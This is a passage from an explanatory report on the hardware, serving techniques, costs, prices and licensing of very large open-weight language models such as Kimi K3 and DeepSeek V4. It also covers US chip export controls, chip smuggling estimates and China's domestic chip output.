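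For K3.1 Pro, 72 chips could read the weights in 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 22 for one server. They also do arithmetic nine times as fast, so arithmetic still becomes the limit at a batch of about 3,800 for the whole group. A large group of chips therefore needs no more simultaneous users than one server does, but it can answer them much faster.

Spreading a model's experts across many chips creates network traffic, because each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second each, while links between ordinary servers carry 50 to 100. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways to connect and divide up the chips for K3 and found that communication took 89% of the time on average. The fastest arrangement finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in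 3.55. The average includes arrangements that no operator would choose, but the range shows how much the network affects speed.

When a long prompt arrives at a server that is busy writing answers, other users have to wait for their next token. Operators avoid this by using one group of machines to read prompts (prefill) and sending the stored context to another group that writes the answers (decode). They can then adjust the ratio of prefill to decode machines. LMSYS got the highest throughput from K3, 2,633 tokens a second per chip, with two prefill groups feeding two decode groups. With one prefill group feeding four decode groups, each user got more than 86 tokens a second, but total throughput fell.

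**Reusing stored prompts.** An agent resends the whole conversation at each step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded coding sessions, and the median request to DeepSeek V4 Pro had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. More than 95% of the input in such sessions can come from a cache, so the server has to process only the few thousand new tokens.

A cached conversation can be reused only if the next request reaches a chip that still has it. When Quilici and colleagues split the cache into four private parts in a test with another model, MiniMax M3, only 28.8% of the input came from the cache, compared with 96% in theory. Memory also limits how much context a server can hold. B300 servers had room for about 43 million tokens of DeepSeek V4 Pro's context, and B200 servers for 22 million. The B300 servers have only 50% more memory, but they had about twice the room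 for context because the model's weights take up the same space on both.

Reuse is harder with K3 because its linear-attention layers overwrite their stored grids with every token, so the server can't go back to an earlier point unless it has saved a copy. vLLM saves one at the end of each prompt, and can also save copies at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens, and wherever two requests turn out to share the same beginning.

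In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, so the quality of the text stays the same. With this method, vLLM raised K3's speed for a single user on 16 chips from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per step for code and other predictable text, and 2.6 for creative writing.

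Speculative decoding helps less in a large batch, which leaves little of the spare computing capacity it relies on. In a sparse model, checking the guesses also activates more experts, whose weights the chips have to read. LMSYS found that K3 typically rejected five of the eight positions it checked in ordinary chat. LMSYS raised throughput by 68% with 256 users by checking only the more promising guesses.

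The gains from these methods add up. Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* compared plain serving with a combination of separate machines, cache-aware routing, guessing ahead and moving stored context to cheaper memory. On the same 24 chips, the combination produced about three times as much output as plain serving.

### What the measurements show

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), which tests models on real hardware at different batch sizes. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) shows that a chip's total output falls as each user's speed rises. When each user got 30 tokens a second, a chip processed 7,855 tokens a second in total. The total fell to 4,051 at 100 per user and to 2,027 at 200. The drop was much steeper in a test of GLM-5, where raising each user's speed tenfold cut the total by a factor of about 30.

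SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) compares hardware at a fixed 50 tokens a second per user, as of August:

| Hardware | Chips joined by fast links | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 8,047 |
| B300 | 8 | 6,083 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 4,579 |
| B200 | 8 | 3,976 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 1,622 |

These totals count prompts as well as answers. In coding sessions, nearly all tokens are in prompts, and most of those come from the cache, so the number of newly written tokens is far smaller.

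The large racks beat eight-chip servers of the same generation by 32% and 15%, modest gains that may grow with better software. Patel and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which engineers had been tuning for a year, and found that a chip in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in a B200 server when each user received 60 tokens a second. At 130 tokens a second per user, the advantage almost vanished because the batches were small enough to fit on eight chips.

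The chip's generation can matter more than the size of the group. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts R1's cost per token on a GB200 rack at about a seventh of the cost on the older H100. For K3, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports that a GB300 rack has 169 times the throughput per chip of the H200, which belongs to the same generation as the H100. But nobody has tuned K3 for those older chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, so the sevenfold figure is the better guide to what the hardware itself contributes.

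The fullest account of a real service, though now old, comes from DeepSeek, which published figures for V3 and R1 covering 24 hours in February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. Users sent 608 billion tokens, 56% of which came from the cache, and the models generated 168 billion. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Each eight-chip server in the decode group generated about 14,800 tokens a second and each user received 20 to 22, so each server handled roughly 700 users at once. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, DeepSeek spread the experts over many servers to get larger batches.

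### What closed labs gain from size

A closed lab can direct all the demand for a model to its own machines. Steady demand keeps the batches full, and the lab can fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent. The same hardware can also produce many more tokens when requests can wait. In an industry test reported by StorageReview, four GB300 racks produced 2.49 million tokens a second from DeepSeek-R1 when they could process the requests in any order, but 1.56 million when they had to answer promptly.

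Closed labs can also fit models and chips to each other. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic runs Claude Code on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Patel and colleagues. A closed lab can spend months adapting its software to a model before anyone uses it, whereas a company that hosts an open-weight model may get the weights on the day of release. DeepSeek V4 ran very slowly on AMD's chips when it came out. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's engineers had made it run more than 100 times faster on them by day 26.

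That delay is shorter when the developer cooperates. Moonshot showed K3's design to vLLM's developers before the release and helped them plan its cache, and Nvidia wrote some of the code. Umans, a small host, had no such arrangement. Its *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes using parts of SGLang and vLLM to build a service with separate prefill and decode machines, following the plan Moonshot has published for its own service.

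New hardware may give the largest buyers a more important lead if they receive it first. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that the new Vera Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput of GB300 racks for the same electricity. That is the manufacturer's best case, but even a small fraction of that improvement would exceed the gain from moving K3 from a B300 server to a GB300 rack.

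The closed labs' models are probably not much easier to serve. Quilici and colleagues believe that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5 each have about as many parameters as K3. If so, Anthropic faces much the same problem of reading a model's parameters from memory.

### Hosts pool the demand for open-weight models

A host of an open-weight model can fill a batch with requests from thousands of companies that use the same weights, so no single customer has to fill one alone. Several hosts can also offer the same model and compete on speed and price. Fireworks (2026) says its daily volume has grown from 15 trillion tokens to more than 40 trillion since its previous funding round. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The comparison excludes ChatGPT and uses a summer figure for Fireworks but a spring figure for OpenAI.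 It also counts all tokens equally, although a small model needs far less computation per token than a large one.

Measured speeds for K3 imply that, at 50 tokens a second per user, a fully used B300 server processes about 4.2 billion tokens a day and a GB300 rack about 50 billion. A host with too little demand to fill one server pays for idle chips, so halving its traffic nearly doubles its cost per token. Moving from one full server to one full rack raises throughput per chip by about a third, or perhaps threefold with well-tuned software. A second rack adds capacity but raises throughput per chip little further.

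A host would want more than one rack so that it can run prefill and decode on separate machines, keep spares in case something breaks, and serve enough users for the peaks and lulls to even out. Several racks would be enough for this, hence the estimate of a few hundred billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's service in early 2025 was larger, at 776 billion tokens a day. It needed 278 servers at peak and 227 on average, so demand varied even at that size, but not by enough to leave most of the chips idle.

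By this estimate, Fireworks' volume would fill about 800 racks if all of it were K3 coding traffic, but it is spread over many models. Most of it runs on versions that customers have adapted. The Next Web (2026) gives the adapted share as 95%, while *OpCo PortCo Profile*, a page from the investment firm Operator Collective, gives 65%. Customers with different weights can't fully share a batch. If an adaptation is a small add-on to the original weights, the server can read the original weights once for everybody and compute each add-on separately. Only a fully retrained copy needs its own batch.

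Even if the 95% figure is right and none of the adapted models share anything, 2 trillion tokens a day still run on unmodified models. That is enough for forty racks, though some of the models will have few users. A large host can therefore probably save as much from batching on the best-known open-weight models as the closed labs do on their own. It can't do this for an unpopular model, and the problem gets worse as models grow, because a host has to reserve at least eight of Nvidia's newest chips for a model the size of K3 before it has any customers.

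## What does it cost to run a model with trillions of parameters?

Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a quarter of the price of the best closed models, but the model produces so much text that part of the saving can disappear. A company that wants to run its own copy needs a machine that recently rented for about $470,000 a year. At that price, the company saves money only if the machine is busy most of the time.

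### Prices per token

These were the list prices on 25 November 2026, in dollars per million tokens, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a comparison by a billing-software company:

| Model | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (from 1 December) | closed | 4.00 | 20.00 |
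| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open-weight | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 0.66–1.32 | 1.98–3.96 |

DeepSeek charges its higher price at peak hours. (It also now answers requests for V4 Pro with the smaller V4.1-Flash.)

The best open-weight model costs as much as the closed labs' mid-range models. In July, Fortune (2026) listed output prices of $50 for Claude Fable, $15 for Kimi K3 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Since then, Anthropic and Moonshot have cut their prices, while DeepSeek has raised its own by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Mozilla calls DeepSeek's increase the first rise in an open-weight model's list price.

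### Prices per task

What a customer pays for a piece of work depends on how many tokens the model uses:

cost per task = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

A model at half the price loses its advantage once it uses twice as many tokens.

In July, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost $10.57 per task on a test of long office jobs, more than Claude Opus 4.8 and about ten times as much as K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6. K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task, compared with 42,000 for K2.6, and each token cost 3.75 times as much. Together, these increases would make a task nearly 11 times as expensive.

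At K3's price, 120,000 output tokens cost only $1.80. Most of the remaining $8.77 must have been spent on input, because an agent sends the conversation back to the model at every step. K3 took 83 steps per task, compared with 67 for Claude Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that takes many steps is therefore expensive even if each of its messages is short. It is also slow. K3 needed 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

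K3.1 Pro is cheaper but still wordy. It generated 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similarly priced models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At $10 per million, that output costs $1,500 instead of $870. K3.1 Pro could well cost more to use than a closed model with the same list price and typical token use, which GPT-6.2 Sol may be.

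K3.1 Pro compares better with Opus 5.5. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task on the index, while Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much. Opus 5.5's list prices are only twice as high. Solvimon notes that recent Claude models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, which could account for most of the remaining difference.

These figures are costs per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The cost per finished task is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. On ProgramBench, a coding test, Opus 5.5 scored 65.0% and K3.1 Pro 31.5%, so K3.1 Pro's price advantage of 2.8 times per attempt would shrink to about 1.4 times per success. This estimate assumes that the cost ratio on ProgramBench is the same as on the index, and it excludes the time spent identifying failed attempts.

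Buyers can reduce the bill in several ways. K3.1 Pro has three levels of reasoning effort, as Willison notes, and the lower levels use fewer tokens. Because the weights are public, a host can also retrain a model to produce shorter output, as Fireworks did with K3. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists a 40% discount for jobs that can wait.

Moonshot charges double for a version of K3.1 Pro that is two to three times as fast, because faster serving costs more per token. SemiAnalysis put the cost of serving K3 at $0.10 per million tokens when each user gets 50 tokens a second, $0.15 at 100 and $0.30 at 150. These figures cover input and output tokens together, most of them cached input, so they aren't comparable with the list price for output.

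### The machine

The smallest machine suitable for running K3.1 Pro has eight B300 chips. The model takes up 1,561 of the machine's 2,304 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 743 for users' conversations, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

Spheron rented out a machine with eight B300s for $53.92 an hour on 12 November, or $472,000 a year if the price held. Serving 64 requests at once, K3.1 Pro generated 2,073 tokens a second on such a machine, or 179 million a day. The table compares the resulting cost per million tokens with Moonshot's output price of $10. It also shows the cost at two lower hourly rates from SemiAnalysis' July survey, one for ordinary rental and one for a large cloud company that owns its chips.

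| Hourly cost of eight B300s | Cost per year | Per million output tokens, full use | Per million, one-tenth use | Daily output needed to match $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $53.92 (Spheron, November) | $472,000 | $7.22 | $72 | 129 million (72% use) |
| $24.00 (retail rental, July) | $210,000 | $3.22 | $32 | 58 million (32% use) |
| $18.08 (large owner, July) | $158,000 | $2.42 | $24 | 43 million (24% use) |

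At 10% utilization, even the large owner pays more than twice Moonshot's price. That owner would just break even if the machine were fully busy for a 40-hour working week, or 24% of all hours, and idle the rest of the time. An ordinary company would probably pay more to own one.

The cost per token is highest when the hardware serves a single user. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware, measured 101 tokens a second for one K3 user and a total of 1,759 for 64 users. At Spheron's price, the single user's tokens would cost almost $150 per million.

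The table leaves out input tokens, which the machine has to process and Moonshot's customers also pay for. Umans tested K3 with 8,192-token prompts, 1,000-token answers and an empty cache. One B300 machine generated at most 907 tokens a second, and the same work would cost $86 an hour at K3.1 Pro's prices. On these figures, Spheron's customer would break even at 63% use instead of 72%.

Coding agents, by contrast, raise the break-even point, because most of their input is cached and Moonshot charges only $0.20 per million cached tokens. For a request with 88,000 tokens of input, 95% of it cached, and 413 tokens of output, Moonshot would charge about 3 cents, averaging $0.34 per million tokens. That is about the median request size that SemiAnalysis recorded for another model. A B300 machine can process about 4.2 billion such tokens a day, so it would have to run at 92% of capacity to break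 even at Spheron's price, and at 31% for the large owner.

That is about 44,000 requests a day for the renter and 15,000 for the owner. A company with 200 programmers would reach 15,000 if each programmer's agents made 75 requests a day, provided the requests didn't all arrive in the same few hours.

The discounted service costs $6 per million output tokens for work that can wait until the machine is free. Spheron's customer can't match that price even at full use, unless long prompts add much to the bill from Moonshot.

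One machine also isn't enough for a dependable service. Umans recommends four, with separate ones for reading prompts and writing answers, which would cost $1.9 million a year at Spheron's rate. At that cheap rate, Spheron can take the machines back without notice. Neither figure includes the cost of the engineers who keep the service running.

### Scarce memory and older chips

Spheron's November price is more than double the retail rate in the July survey. The two prices come from different sellers, and short-term rental prices are erratic. Spheron's price for H100s doubled in one afternoon. But memory is scarce in 2026. Android Authority, citing the market researcher IDC, reported on 3 December that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity.

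A memory shortage especially affects very large sparse models because their owners must buy enough memory to hold all the parameters, even though each token uses only a fraction of them.

Older chips are easier to find but a poor substitute. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour. These chips can't do four-bit arithmetic, so they convert the weights to sixteen bits during computation, and the model nearly fills their memory. Spheron cites a similar set-up that generated 14 tokens a second across four users. At Spheron's price of $70.40 an hour for 32 H100s, that comes to about $1,400 per million tokens. Better links between the chips would help somewhat, but approaching Moonshot's price would take a hundredfold improvement.

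### Open to whom?

Anyone may download K3.1 Pro, but few can run it. 问舟 also notes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards cannot run the model. Most users of an open-weight model this large rent access to it, and they can choose between several companies.

That choice is still useful when a developer retires a model. Moonshot plans to retire its whole K2 series by the end of December 2026, and customers who depend on a K2 model can move to another host or run it themselves. The K2 models have a trillion parameters, and a machine with eight H200s can hold one. But Spheron puts the cost at about $5.21 per million tokens, whereas Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for K2.6. Even at this smaller size, people usually run a model themselves for privacy, control or permanence, and seldom to save money.

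High computing costs were the most common obstacle to using open models in Mozilla's survey of developers, named by 27%. But developers who gave up on open models cited cost about as often as those who kept using them, and complained more about the work of running the models.

Compression can't do much more for K3. Moonshot already stores most of the weights at four bits and trained the model to tolerate that. Rounding all of them to two bits would shrink the model to about 0.7 terabytes, which would still require three B300s just to hold the weights. The model would probably also make more mistakes, since Moonshot didn't train it for such coarse rounding.

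The alternative is a smaller model. In September, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below, according to Mozilla. Those are large gaps for hard problems, and small models fall even further behind in factual recall. But the savings can be even larger. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of serving DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s at $0.011 per million tokens and V4.1-Flash at $0.004, a ninth and a twenty-fifth of K3's cost.

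Those ratios are surprising because K3 has only about twice as many active parameters as V4 Pro. One likely reason is that K3's weights leave less memory for conversations, which keeps batches small. DeepSeek's design also needs little memory for long texts, and engineers have had more time to tune the software for it.

### What large hosts owe Moonshot

Hosts avoid idle machines by pooling many customers, but Moonshot's licence limits who may do so freely. The 2025 licence for Kimi K2 asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name. For K3, Moonshot added a condition, quoted by Willison, for companies that sell access to models. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve consecutive months.

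The threshold applies to total revenue, however little of it comes from K3, so it covers every big cloud company and probably most of the well-known hosts. This clause doesn't affect a bank that runs K3 only for its own staff, because the bank isn't selling access to models. K3.1 Pro also has its own licence.

Selected partners such as Fireworks and Baseten prepared before K3's release and share revenue with Moonshot, according to Umans, which has no agreement with Moonshot. On the day the weights came out, seven companies offered K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. Revenue sharing may discourage hosts from undercutting Moonshot, although Umans doesn't share revenue and charges the same for output. The prices may also match because costs are high or because hosts follow the best-known seller.

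The licence matters for the gap because it gives Moonshot a share of what its largest hosts earn. It also weakens one of the main benefits buyers get from open weights, where competing hosts push the price down towards the cost of serving.

### Very large closed models

Closed labs face the same costs. GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released in February 2025, cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times as much as GPT-4o. It was also slow. In April, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July because the new GPT-4.1 matched or beat it on many tasks at a much lower cost.

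The sizes of closed models are mostly guesswork. GPT-4 was rumoured to have about 1.8 trillion parameters. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that its successor, GPT-4o, had only about 200 billion, based partly on its speed and price. If Claude Fable 5 is about as large as Kimi K3, as SemiAnalysis believes, Anthropic was charging over three times as much as Moonshot in July for a model that needed similar hardware. List prices are therefore a poor guide to size, since a lab can also charge more for being ahead.

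A lab can avoid much of the serving cost by selling a smaller model distilled from a large one, as OpenAI does with its "mini" models. The lab pays to train the large model once, then serves customers with the smaller one, which costs less to run. Prices across Anthropic's and OpenAI's current models run from $40 per million output tokens down to $10 or less, but neither company says which of these models were distilled from which.

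Open-weight developers can do the same with their own models, but once they publish the teacher, anyone else can use it too.

### Do running costs limit the size of models?

Some argue that the cost of running a model limits its useful size more than the cost of training it does, and the arithmetic supports this for popular models. Kimi K3's pretraining took an estimated 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take 1.5 to 4.6 million chip-hours on B300s running at 40% of their rated eight-bit speed, which would cost $5 million to $14 million at the July retail rate. Moonshot's actual cost depends on which chips it used.

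Serving K3 on 22 to 66 eight-chip machines for a year takes as many chip-hours as its final pretraining run. Those machines could process roughly 90 to 280 billion tokens of coding traffic a day. DeepSeek's service was handling 776 billion tokens a day in early 2025, so a successful developer, or the companies hosting its model, can spend more on serving within a year than on the final pretraining run.

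GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence, because OpenAI withdrew it after paying for its training. OpenAI could save only the cost of running the model, and customers evidently didn't find it good enough to justify that cost.

However, the calculation leaves out reinforcement learning and experiments, which can cost much more than the final run. A developer with few customers may spend far more on research than on serving. Buyers will also pay for a large model if it is clearly better. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $40 per million output tokens for their best models, four times the price of K3.1 Pro.

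Running costs therefore seem to limit the size of the models that labs sell widely, while research and training budgets limit what they can build. A closed lab can train a model too expensive for most customers and use it to train other models or for its own research. An open-weight developer that depends on outside hosts has less freedom because those hosts must be able to run its model. If K3 were 50% larger, its weights would take up 2,341 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of an eight-chip B300 machine.

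## What have chip export controls done to the gap?

American export controls have probably added between one and five months to the lag of Chinese open-weight models. This estimate is rough because the controls are older than ChatGPT, so there is no period without them for comparison. The controls have also leaked badly, and in 2026 Beijing held up hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington was willing to let China buy.

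The controls affect open-weight models because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. American developers can buy chips without these restrictions, so a strong open-weight release from Amazon or Nvidia could shorten the lag behind closed models even if China got no more chips.

### The rules since October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

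The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second, left the arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and restricted every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some slower chips with high performance for their area. This ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, because of its memory and link speeds, but in July it agreed to grant licences.

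President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January, with case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples before export.

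Nvidia also sought permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips, but the Trump administration refused, as 黃 (2026), in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*, reports. The table gives approximate figures for the main chips:

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 600 | restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 400 | allowed until October 2023 |
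| H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | 900 | restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | 400 | allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | 900 | allowed until April 2025, licensed since July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 | case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 | not approved |

Few H200s have reached Chinese data centres, mainly because of Beijing's import restrictions. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites a November Reuters report that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

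Those 600,000 chips have about a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025. China wants to depend less on American technology, and its government evidently accepts a shortage now to achieve that.

BIS has tried to control more than direct sales. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for chips worldwide and for the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026. On the same day, BIS restricted renting chips to Chinese companies abroad.

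### Which work each limit slows

Pretraining, like reading a prompt, depends mainly on arithmetic speed. Going by TPP, one H100 can do as much of this work as almost seven H20s. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so slow links between them leave them idle.

The first rule limited those links, but engineers could partly work around it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and reduced traffic between servers by limiting each token to experts on at most four of them. It also set aside part of each chip to manage communication. The 2023 rule was harder to work around because it restricted computing power, which better routing can't replace.

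How fast a chip generates text depends mainly on how fast it reads memory, at least until batches become large. The H20 reads memory about 20% faster than the H100, so it can generate text for a small batch slightly faster despite its slow arithmetic. The H20 was therefore poorly suited to pretraining but good for serving, although it processes long prompts slowly.

Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work. The model writes many attempts at each task, which needs fast memory, and then the chips update the weights, which needs a lot of arithmetic and good links between chips. The attempts don't depend on one another, so a developer can generate them on separate groups of chips and send only the text and scores to the machines that do the training. Chips that are too slow or too poorly connected for pretraining can still do much of this work.

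Limiting only a chip's arithmetic speed thus hurt Chinese developers less as the field moved from pretraining to reasoning models in 2024 and 2025. BIS responded in December 2024 by restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory next to the processor in an AI chip. Later limits on the H20 and H200 also took memory speed into account.

### Stockpiles and rented chips

Chinese companies bought early whenever they expected a ban. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 A100s before the first export rule. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to *The Information*, but the April restriction came before Nvidia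 could deliver them all.

Renting chips was simpler and legal. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use the newest Nvidia chips as long as they stayed outside China and someone else owned them.

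The Singapore company Megaspeed, one of the largest providers of rented computing power, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* (2026). In a smaller case, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

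Chinese companies' own subsidiaries abroad had less freedom. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they need licences wherever they are (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The January rule for the H200 didn't help them, so BIS might grant a licence for an Alibaba data centre in Hangzhou but would normally refuse a licence for one in Malaysia.

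The November rule closes much of the rental route. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that restricted chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. They also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

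The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, and INF Tech's reported cluster was about seven times larger. At 40% of their rated eight-bit speed, 330 B200s would take about two months to repeat Kimi K2's pretraining run and 6 to 19 months to repeat Kimi K3's. The limit rules out pretraining a leading model at one site in a reasonable time. It restricts experiments and serving less, because developers can more easily split that work among unconnected data centres.

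Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, cite a report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans. But the article also notes that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

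### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell finished machines to others, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, besides renting out capacity, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing.

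Criminal cases give only a lower limit on smuggling. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or a few thousand chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

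Nanos and colleagues estimate that far more restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The lower count assumes newer, faster chips, so the total computing power would equal that of roughly 1.1 to 1.7 million H100s. That is at most about as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

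Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records leaving for China. That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server sent legally through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of the servers are also ordinary ones that need no licence.

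The prices are better evidence. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers and about the price of a machine with eight AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the shipments visible in public statistics were worth at least $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy about 27,500 machines, with 220,000 chips in total.

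Public data support perhaps a fifth to a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on private sources and on shipments from other years and countries, including the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source. Even the publicly supported part is large by the standards of Chinese AI. But the chips are spread over many buyers, and no public count shows how many went to developers of open-weight models.

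### What China can make itself

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. The Ascend 910C has a bit over three-quarters of the H100's arithmetic speed and nearly the same memory speed. Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system has about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but uses roughly four times as much electricity.

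Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. If Huawei met that target, its 2026 output would have the computing power of about 460,000 H100s, less than that of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

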